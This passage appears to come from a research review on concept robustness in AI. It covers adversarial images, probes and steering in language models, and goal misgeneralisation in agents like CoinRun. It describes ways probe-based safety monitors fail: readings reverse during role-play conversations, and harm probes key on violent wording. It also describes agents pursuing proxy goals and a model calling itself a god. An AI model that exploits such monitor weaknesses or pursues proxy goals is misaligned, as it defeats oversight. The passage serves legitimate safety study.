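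CLIP is good evidence that a network can form a concept that covers both photos and sketches. It is weaker evidence that a concept learned from photos will extend to sketches by itself, because CLIP was trained on many of the kinds of image that count as a shift for ResNet-101. Similarly, an assistant's concept of harm might cover insults, injuries and fraud because people write about all of them, but still miss a kind of harm that nobody has described.

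### Newer image-language models

Jia and colleagues tested 22 models that combine images and text, including several versions of CLIP and SigLIP2, a newer related model from Google. They used naturally hard photos, photos with misleading words on them (such as "dog" on a picture of a cat), and generated pictures of animals in unusual scenes. SigLIP2 was the most robust overall. Jia and colleagues suggest its training data may explain this, but they didn't test that.

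CLIP identified the animal in 38% of the unusual scenes, choosing from ten animals, but this figure needs some caution because of how the pictures were made. A search program wrote the descriptions for the image generator and favoured those whose pictures fooled a classifier, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". CLIP itself scored whether each picture still matched the intended animal, so a few pictures may not show the animal clearly.

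Some of the models were versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. These versions did worse than ordinary CLIP on naturally hard photos (34%) and on photos of objects with misleading labels physically attached (32%). Making a model more robust to one kind of change can evidently make it less robust to another.

CLIP responds to the printed word "dog" because its concept of a dog covers the written name as well as the animal. This gives an attacker another way to activate the concept, as in the piggy-bank example. Jia and colleagues attribute the failures with misleading words partly to CLIP's reliance on local texture, but the printed word does not resemble dog fur.

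### When the concept overrides the picture

Robustness tests usually change surface details without changing the correct answer, so they reward models for ignoring changes. A model that always answered "four" when asked how many legs a mammal has would pass these tests. To detect this failure, researchers have to change the fact being asked about. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of image-language models, describes tests that do this, such as editing the numbers in a chart or moving an object to the other side of a scene. Models often repeat their original answer after these changes, even though it is no longer correct.

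In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues added a leg to realistic pictures of birds and mammals and asked five leading models to count the legs. On average, the models were right 2.12% of the time. Most wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs, and the models had no trouble with unaltered pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0% on the animals, 2.0% on altered logos and 10.4% on flags with the wrong number of stars or stripes.

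Difficulty seeing fine details is probably part of the reason, since the models did slightly worse on birds than on mammals, and birds have thinner legs. But this doesn't explain the errors on flags, whose stripes are easy to see. Removing the backgrounds also raised accuracy by about 21 points across the tasks, although it added no information about the object. The familiar backgrounds therefore seem to have prompted the models to give the usual answer.

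These models had very stable concepts of a dog and a flag, and relied on those concepts when they should have counted. Newer models may do better on these particular pictures. The risk for alignment is that a model misjudges a case that looks familiar but differs in the detail that matters. For example, an assistant might recognise a signed consent form and treat it as consent even though the form names a different operation.

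### Adversarial images

Tiny changes to the pixels can fool a classifier, as with the apple labelled as a toaster, partly because networks add up many small contributions. As a simplified example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each weight is about 0.01 in size. Somebody changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by

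150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.015. A network can therefore tolerate visible noise but fail on a much fainter, deliberately chosen pattern.

A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this pattern is more than a meaningless quirk of one network. They altered small photos from CIFAR-10 so faintly that people would hardly notice, in a way that made a network assign each photo to a randomly chosen class. They then trained a new network on the altered photos, using those classes as labels. Most of the labels would look wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified 63% of unaltered test photos, compared with 10% for guessing.

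The faint patterns must therefore help predict the class in ordinary photos too. A model's representation of "apple" combines features people would recognise with patterns they don't notice. The two nearly always occur together in natural photos, so the model and a person agree. But a search for whatever scores highest on "apple" can raise the score using the patterns alone.

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the two concepts closer together. Their classifier receives each image at several resolutions, with added noise, and combines answers from several of its layers. Under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, it was right 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. An ordinary network scores close to zero. The changes that fooled the classifier often made sense to people. For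 example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the cloud's white as snow. The convergent abstraction hypothesis relies on this multi-resolution result.

Later that year Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr disputed the result. An attack usually chooses its changes by following the gradient, which measures how strongly each input value affects the answer. They argued that the noise and the combining of answers hid the useful gradients without removing the weakness. They reported that attacks adapted to the design reduced accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort replied in January 2025 that their code had let changes exceed the agreed limit by up to 20 times. Their corrected figures are 11% for CIFAR-10 and 14% for CIFAR-100.

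Even with the correction, most of the claimed robustness is gone, so these classifiers are no longer evidence that the right design gives a network people's concepts of clouds and mountains. There is still some evidence that design affects what a network's mistakes look like, and Fort maintains that attacks within the limit often produce changes that people can interpret. The hypothesised danger from optimisation pressure is, if anything, more plausible now, because a better attack broke most of the apparent agreement with people.

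### Training on human similarity judgements

Most of these studies compare existing models or change the training images. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) came closer to intervening on conceptual structure, by training models to organise their representations more as people do. They had found that image models represent close relatives, such as breeds of dog, fairly well but are much worse at broad relations. One standard classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of similarities in texture, colour or background.

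The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. In each trial, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. A model can do the same task by measuring how similar its representations of the pictures are. If S is the similarity of a pair, the probability that the model picks pictures 1 and 2 as the pair that belongs together is

P(1, 2) = exp(S₁₂) / [exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃)]

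Suppose the pictures show a dog, a fish and a chair, and the similarity is 2 between the dog and the fish and 1 for each other pair. The model then pairs the two animals, leaving the chair as the odd one out, with probability 0.58.

The training had three steps:

1. Muttenthaler and colleagues took a version of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, as a teacher and adjusted its representations with a single linear transformation to match the human judgements, including how uncertain people were. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 67%.
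2. They sorted ImageNet photos into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations. From these they drew 10 million sets of three, each with two photos from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities.
3. They fine-tuned other models to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

To test the result at several levels of abstraction, they collected new judgements from 473 people on sets of three pictures. The *coarse* sets show three different kinds of thing, the *fine* sets show three pictures from one category, and the *boundary* sets show two pictures from one category and one from another. The table shows how often each model chose the same picture as the majority of people. ViT-B (medium) and ViT-L (large) are classifiers trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2 was trained on images without labels.

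| Model | Coarse, before and after | Fine, before and after | Boundary, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1%, 67.7% | 46.0%, 60.0% | 88.7%, 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 35.5%, 68.6% | 40.8%, 59.5% | 93.7%, 94.2% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4%, 68.6% | 57.7%, 62.2% | 89.7%, 93.5% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9%, 68.5% | 53.4%, 60.9% | 82.0%, 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (no fine-tuning) | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
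| One person, compared with the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Before fine-tuning, ViT-L was excellent at telling categories apart but barely better than chance at judging how they relate. On coarse and boundary sets, the fine-tuned models agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did, which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority. Even for photos of everyday things, a person agreed with the others on only 62% of the coarse sets, and people may well agree less about concepts such as fairness.

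Better-organised concepts did help under shift. One group of readout-stability tests, which included Living-17 and Entity-30, required a simple classifier to recognise new subtypes of each class, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. Fine-tuning on the human-like judgements improved every model on all four datasets, and more than doubled ViT-B's accuracy on one of them. But both the datasets and the fine-tuning used ImageNet photos, so the models may already have been trained on images of the "new" subtypes, though without their labels.

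On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. The average gain was 5.6 points, according to the detailed results published with Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2024 preprint. Gains were smaller for corrupted images (1.8 points) and renditions (1.4 points), and SigLIP got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, which was stronger to begin with, changed little or got worse on shifted versions of ImageNet.

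The pattern fits the layer experiments, where adapting to corrupted images mainly required changing the early layers. Rearranging a network's concepts can help if it represents a lizard as similar to fruit, but not if its early layers have failed to pick out the lizard in a blurred photo.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from the human judgements by repeating the fine-tuning with a teacher that had never been adjusted to match people. When models had to learn new classes from one labelled example each, most of the improvement remained, so much of it came from copying a strong teacher on well-chosen sets of photos. The human judgements added a small but consistent amount. This comparison covered learning from few examples, so it leaves open how much the human judgements contributed under shift.

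Weaker evidence suggests that they mattered there too. The teacher improved at recognising new breeds and other subtypes after fine-tuning on its own adjusted judgements, and some of the other models overtook it on one dataset. But human judgements alone were not enough. Fine-tuning directly on THINGS, which covers only 1,854 pictures, usually made models worse at learning from one example.

This is the best evidence in this part of the literature that improving conceptual structure can increase robustness, but the benefit is modest and shrinks for the strongest model tested. The judgements are also about which things are alike, not which are good or bad, so they don't test attachment.

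Matching the brain's *sensory* representations can also help. *Monkey upload* describes earlier experiments that trained the early layers of networks to resemble a macaque's primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges and bars. Those networks became more robust to common corruptions and adversarial images.

### More accurate but less human-like

Some comparisons suggest that image models are already close to human vision. *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025) compared 26 models with people's ratings of how similar pairs of pictures are. Distances between the models' representations explained 87% of the variation in distances derived from the ratings, while differences between raw pixels explained 8%. CLIP and a similar model were consistently among the closest to people.

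Muttenthaler and colleagues found much weaker agreement in ratings from the same source. Before fine-tuning, ViT-B's correlation with people was only 0.09 for pictures of varied objects. The main reason for the difference is probably that Carstensen and colleagues grouped pairs with similar values and averaged them to get smoother curves. Averaging can reveal a clear overall trend even when a model predicts individual pairs poorly, and a classifier has to deal with individual images.

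*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* reports that both networks' and macaques' choices differ more from those of human adults as tasks become more abstract. The study compared over 200 networks with macaques, US adults and children, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia, on three tasks that involved matching pictures by meaning, by the regularity of shapes and by the relations between things. The networks' internal representations still shared some structure with those of all the human groups, so similar representations don't guarantee similar decisions.

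Greater accuracy does not reliably make a model more human-like either. In 2022 Fel and colleagues compared the parts of an image that people found important for recognising an object with the parts that most affected each of 84 networks. The most accurate networks had become less like people in this respect. Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that more accurate networks were also getting worse at predicting activity in a region of the macaque brain important for recognising objects.

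Before fine-tuning, size didn't help Muttenthaler and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers either. The smallest of the three agreed with people most often on coarse sets (40%, compared with 35% for the largest) and was the best at recognising new subtypes. After fine-tuning, the largest was the best at both.

The conflict between accuracy and human-likeness is avoidable. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people used, and these networks became both more human-like and more accurate. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so the researchers had to add information about which parts people used.

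## Reading concepts from inside language models under changed conditions

Language models need abstract concepts such as truth and harm to predict text, whereas experiments on image models reveal little about these concepts. Researchers can record a language model's internal activity to test whether its representation of a concept still works under changed conditions, and alter that activity to test whether the model uses the concept. Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, partly because companies seldom publish the weights of their strongest models.

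### Fitting a probe and steering with it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. Fitting a linear probe takes four steps:

1. A researcher collects a few hundred labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false.
2. The model processes each example, and the researcher records the numbers at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over several tokens.
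3. A program finds weights *w* and an offset *b* that make the score *w* · *x* + *b* positive for true statements and negative for false ones, as far as possible. Here *x* is the recorded activity.
4. The researcher tests the probe on examples that the program didn't use.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token, and the program finds *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. The probe classifies a statement with activity (2, 1) as true because it scores 2, and one with activity (0, 1) as false because it scores −2.

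None of this changes the model. Steering does, by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activity while the model is running:

x_new = x + αw

With α = 0.8, the activity of the second statement moves from (0, 1) to (1.6, 0.2), and its score rises to 2. The later layers then compute from the altered activity. If the model's output changes from rejecting the statement to endorsing it, the model's behaviour depends on that direction. If the output stays the same, the model may encode the property without using it, so a successful probe alone is evidence about stability at most. Strong steering can also produce activity that no real text would cause, so it may show an effect the direction can have but normally doesn't.

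Applying an old probe unchanged after a shift in the data tests whether the same readout still works, while fitting a new probe to the new data tests only whether the information is still present. Applying the old probe is closer to how the model itself operates, because its later layers learned during training to use the outputs of earlier ones and are not retrained for each new input. But the later layers are far more flexible than a linear probe, so they may still work when the probe fails.

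### Concepts shared across descriptions and languages

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can work out a concept from its definition. The model reads a description and has to supply the word. "Earth's natural satellite" and a description of a round, glowing object in the night sky should both produce "moon", although they share almost no words.

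Each test began with example descriptions paired with the right words. LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. Xu and colleagues also tried a misleading example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the string. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead, so it was not simply looking up the description in its prompt.

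They then measured how similar the model's representations of each pair of concepts were, and whether these similarities changed with the number of examples. The similarities with one example correlated at 0.80 with those for 120 examples, and the similarities with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with them. The concepts therefore kept nearly the same relations to one another in different contexts. These relations also matched human judgements fairly well. On the odd-one-out task with everyday objects, the model's representations predicted people's choices 52% of the time, compared with 43% for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and 33% for guessing.

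This is good evidence that language models form conceptual representations, but it doesn't show that the same readout would keep working when the context changes. The relations between concepts can stay the same while the whole arrangement moves, as may have happened with photos and drawings in the image networks. The change in context was also mild, since the extra examples all had the same format.

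Translating a prompt changes its surface form much more. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, by breaking its activity into components called features. They report that the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active when they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

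In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers also tested whether the model uses these concepts. They replaced "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another inside the model, and the output changed accordingly. Switching from opposites to synonyms took about four times the feature's usual strength, and this figure was similar across languages. The consistency suggests that the languages share the feature, although that strength is well outside the model's normal operation.

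In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), models trained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when no language dominated the mixture. This suggests that the shared concepts are not just English ones that result from English dominating most training data. Altering a small set of features in the final layers was enough to change the output language, which fits the view that the middle layers encode the concept and the last layers convert it into words.

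In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic went further with a method that doesn't need labelled examples of a concept. It measures how much each pattern of activity affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't mentioned them. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares these representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can report and reason with. Dehaene and Naccache discuss whether the comparison with consciousness holds in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but the hopeful argument doesn't depend on that.

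The method selects representations by their effect on output, so it provides evidence that the model uses them, which an ordinary probe can't. However, most of a model's processing lies outside this reportable part, so the assistant that deletes medical records could do so without using its concept of harm, even if it could put that concept into words. Averaging over many contexts could also hide a representation whose effect varies between contexts.

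### Probes that fail on another task

A probe for truth could be useful if it worked on any subject, but *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) gave early evidence that a probe might not. The paper tested one on the dataset used to fit it and on eight others. On the original dataset, the probe did nearly 20 percentage points better than asking the model to evaluate its own answer, but it did about 10 points worse on the others.

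In April 2026, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, examined this problem in more detail. They fitted over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were. To score a probe, they discarded the answers it rated least reliable, a few at a time, and measured the average quality of those that remained:

score = (quality with the probe − quality with random discarding) / (quality with perfect discarding − quality with random discarding)

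If the three qualities are 0.78, 0.60 and 0.90, the score is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. A score of 0 is no better than chance. The table shows how the scores of one type of probe, fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, depended on the source of the probe's training data.

| Data used to fit the probe | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
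| Several other datasets, including some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe was more robust than the last-layer probe. This fits the hopeful argument that conceptual representations generalise better, if middle layers are more conceptual. But even the middle-layer probe lost about half its score when it was trained on a different task, and almost all of it on long answers.

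The reason was visible in plots of the model's activity, where correct and incorrect answers partly separated along the probe's directions on familiar data but largely mixed along directions fitted to another task. A new probe fitted to each dataset still worked well, so Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information is still present but its relation to the model's activity changes.

In the two-number example, suppose correct answers to trivia questions have a high first number, while correct summaries have a high second number. A probe fitted to trivia uses only the first number, so it can't separate correct summaries from incorrect ones. A new probe fitted to summaries works because it uses the second number, which is the direction that encodes correctness in summaries.

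Alternatively, the model may have no single representation of correctness. The trivia probe might detect whether a name is familiar, while the summary probe detects whether a sentence matches the source text. Each would predict correctness in its own dataset. Fitting a new probe for each dataset can't distinguish this from one concept encoded in different places.

Stacey and colleagues also estimated reliability from the probability that the model gave to its answer, which requires no fitting. On short answers, this scored 0.57, well above any probe transferred from another task, so something in the model still tracked correctness when those probes did not. On long answers, it scored −0.01.

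Part of the probes' apparent failure also came from how the researchers measured quality. Their main measure was an automatic check of factual consistency. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the middle-layer probe scored 0.68 on short answers from familiar data and 0.45 when trained on a single dataset from another task. This drop is smaller than the one under the main measure, but still large.

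Coarse judgements might transfer better than fine ones. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to small language models to predict how a much larger model would rate solutions to maths problems. The larger model scored qualities such as logic and fluency from 1 to 5. When they fitted the probe to one maths dataset and tested it on another, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was only 10% to 28% for the five-point scores. It was 24% to 63% when the probe only had to tell high quality from low, and they conclude that coarse judgements transfer.

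That conclusion is too generous. Tested on the datasets used to fit them, probes in the same model scored 72% to 93% on the high-or-low choice. There is also a simple rule to compare them with. The researchers balanced the data so that each score from 1 to 5 was equally common, and counted 4 and 5 as high. If the test data had the same balance, always answering "low" would score

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 45%

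Only four of the ten transferred probes beat this. Coarse judgements transferred better than fine ones, but often not well enough to be useful.

### Typos, word order and translation

Sometimes the information itself becomes harder to recover. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French or Spanish. They fitted a new probe to each altered set, so a change in the direction that encodes truth could not by itself explain a probe's failure.

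The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the original statements in one simple dataset, probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. With typos or changes to punctuation or word order, AUC fell roughly in proportion to how unexpected the altered text was for the model. Translation lowered AUC more than this pattern predicts, while adding "not" to a statement lowered it hardly at all.

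When Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions that the model had answered correctly, the probes' scores started higher but declined about as fast as they did on the full set. The scores weren't reliably more robust on familiar subjects than on unfamiliar ones.

These results seem to conflict with both the finding that models share features across languages and the conclusion that information survives a change of task. Some of the conflict comes from the tests. A typo in a city's name can remove information the model needs, and machine translation makes mistakes. The probes also read activity only at the last token, and changing the word order changes which token comes last. Stacey and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in an answer, which should be less sensitive to such changes.

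The findings also concern different things, since a model can have one feature for "small" in three languages without being equally good at judging a historical claim in all three. Judging the claim requires the model to recognise the names, recall the facts and compare them with the statement, and a change in wording could interfere with any of these steps. This harder test is the relevant one for alignment, because an assistant has to recognise that a particular plan is harmful however the plan is worded. Having a concept of harm that is active when someone mentions harm in French isn't enough for that.

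### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A probe can fail even when the model, the language and the type of question all stay the same. In Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, the researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions together with each possible answer. They fitted a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and measured

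margin = Σ [score(question, factual answer) − score(question, non-factual answer)]

over all the questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other scores −1, that question adds 3. If the two scores are reversed, it adds −3.

In the simplest test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. After a few exchanges the margin turned negative, so the direction that had indicated factual answers now indicated false ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed too. Perhaps these probes had detected only the answer the model was supposed to give, which normally matches the facts. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a more robust factuality probe on examples from both ordinary conversations and opposite day.

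That probe reversed as well in longer conversations. In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed about the same. For questions on the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
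|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Its consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra conversation is a clearer case than the consciousness conversation, because people disagree about what an AI system should say about its own consciousness. Gemma had not written either conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues found a similar reversal when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

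They suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, rather than changing its knowledge. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Clearly labelled science fiction had much less effect. This suggests that the model still had the facts, but it also means the probe didn't measure factuality alone. It may have measured something like "what this character would treat as true", which usually matches the facts at the start of a conversation.

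So probes, like learned values, can track a correlated proxy instead of the intended concept. The researchers ruled out one proxy by including opposite day, but another remained. A safety monitor using such a probe might work well in short tests but give reversed readings late in a long conversation, just when the model has taken on an unusual role.

The researchers tested only a few conversations. They measured activity after the answer had been supplied, so these measurements don't show that the representations caused the model's answers. In separate experiments, they steered the model before it answered, and steering in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The reversals were weaker in a mid-sized version of Gemma, and the smallest version showed little change, so greater size alone doesn't seem to prevent the problem.

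### Probes after further training

Further training changes the model itself. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Tsatsos took four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and fitted probes to detect harmful requests in each. He then applied each probe unchanged to two later versions of the same model: an ordinary chat model and a distilled model, which had learned to reason by imitating hundreds of thousands of outputs from a stronger model.

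Each group of test requests used the same alarming words for harmless and harmful purposes, such as killing a Python process (a running program) and killing a person. The original probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. Moving the probes to the distilled models changed their AUCs by −0.011 to +0.010, and moving them to the chat models did so by −0.006 to +0.027.

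The probes worked even though the models' activity had changed considerably. In the distilled models, the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had turned by 30 to 35 degrees. If only this rotation mattered, a probe would keep a share of the separation between harmless and harmful requests equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86%. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%, probably because a probe measures movement only along its own direction, so any part of the rotation at right angles to that direction doesn't affect it.

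Changing the requests hurt the probes' performance more than changing the model did. On requests from another source, the original probes' AUCs were only 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. They flagged up to 3% of ordinary requests, but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The probes apparently relied partly on cues such as violent language, one of the proxies for harm suggested earlier. Wang and colleagues had found a more extreme case in 2026, in which probes for malicious requests did no better than counting words.

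Other work on fine-tuning also finds that representations mostly survive but don't stay exactly the same. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues tested how well sets of features found in base models described the activity of the corresponding chat models. The descriptions were 7% to 8% less accurate. The features were still relevant but became active in different patterns, which the researchers call feature drift. A feature labelled "harm" before fine-tuning could therefore still exist afterwards but respond to somewhat different cases.

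Tsatsos's result is encouraging evidence that a concept can stay stable through further training, but it covers only some kinds of training. He couldn't test reinforcement learning, because the available models trained that way had barely changed from their base models. He also didn't measure behaviour, so the results don't show whether the later models still acted on what the probes detected. That is a question about persistence, and answering it requires experiments that change a model's values by fine-tuning.

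### Recognising harm and declining to help

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that language models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and that the two representations don't always match.

This separation between recognising harm and refusing may be useful. If a moderator asks why a message is abusive, an assistant should recognise the abuse and still help. It may also need to decline a harmless request, for instance if answering would reveal someone's private address to a stranger who seems to mean well. A system that treated "harmful" and "refuse" as the same thing would handle both cases badly.

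But it does mean that training has to connect the two, and that a probe for harm can't confirm that the connection works. To confirm it, researchers would have to steer the model along the harm direction, ideally during the kind of long task where the problem would arise.

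## Experiments on what a learned goal tracks

Probing and steering a finished model can show that it recognises harm, but not what training taught it to pursue. Researchers can test this more directly by training their own agent, a network that chooses actions and learns from rewards, in situations where the intended goal and a proxy always coincide. They then separate the two and see which one the agent follows.

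Most of these agents are small networks that learn one game from scratch. They show that training can attach behaviour to the wrong thing, but they are weaker evidence about a system that has human concepts before its goals form.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin, its only reward. The training levels varied too much for the agent to memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going to the end therefore earned the same reward.

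The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills after a shift but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. An agent that stays capable can do more damage, because it can reach bad outcomes that a less capable agent could not.

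Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the problem, because many coins lie on its way. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that moved right at random collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent was following instead. Their agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was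 highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the place the critic valued most. Inferring a goal from one part of a network can therefore give the wrong answer about the part that controls behaviour.

### Did the agent have a concept of a coin?

The agent's behaviour has two possible explanations. The agent may have had no representation of a coin, because in training the coin gave it no information beyond what the end wall provided. The networks that learned to ignore small objects pasted onto photos similarly lost information about those objects. Alternatively, the agent may have represented the coin but learned to act on something else, just as image classifiers that rely on texture still encode shape. CoinRun is a failure to attach a goal to an available concept only if the second explanation is correct.

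The existing evidence doesn't settle this, because both explanations fit the finding that the critic gave the coin no particular value. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimate, and the maps highlighted both the coin and the end wall. This suggests the network responded to the coin's pixels, but not that it represented coins as a kind of object.

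Fitting a probe for coins in levels where the coin's position varies, or retraining only the last layer on such levels, could reveal a representation of the coin that the agent wasn't using.

A better test would use an agent built on a pretrained language or image-language model, which has a concept of a coin before it plays the game. If that agent ran past the coin, a missing concept could not explain the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a step towards this by Starace (2023), who gave agents ordinary-language descriptions of their task to encourage the intended goal. Fine-tuning experiments on language models come closer to this test, although the goals in them are harder to separate from proxies than a coin is from a wall.

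### How much variation breaks the link to a proxy

Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, so running to the right no longer reliably earned the reward there. The agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more variation helped further.

The variation doesn't have to cover every position either, though the amount needed depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

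*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that a training method can reduce goal misgeneralisation by automatically favouring levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible result. If an agent always runs right, a level with the coin near the start has high regret, so the method would select it for training.

This remedy needs levels that separate the goal from the proxy, with a correct reward in those levels. Both are easy to provide when the goal is a coin, but not when the goal is avoiding harm and the proxy is avoiding disapproval, because human judges give the wrong score whenever they miss the harm.

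*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. If training can't distinguish two goals, it may produce an agent that remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The result shows only that this is possible. Which goal an agent learns depends on what its network and training method make easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

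One of their games illustrates the second case. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers changed the game so that there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, including the half it could not use.

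### Colour, shape and the order of training

Sometimes the intended goal isn't defined well enough to say which behaviour is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to follow colour rather than shape.

Other agents in this maze seemed to prefer shape, the more abstract feature, but *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this mainly to a sensory shortcut in how they detected colour. A computer screen makes yellow by combining red and green light. An agent that detects its goal, a yellow line, through the red channel can therefore mistake a red line for it, which looks like a preference for lines. An agent that uses the green channel goes for the yellow gem instead. Both channels worked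 equally well in training, so which one an agent came to use was arbitrary.

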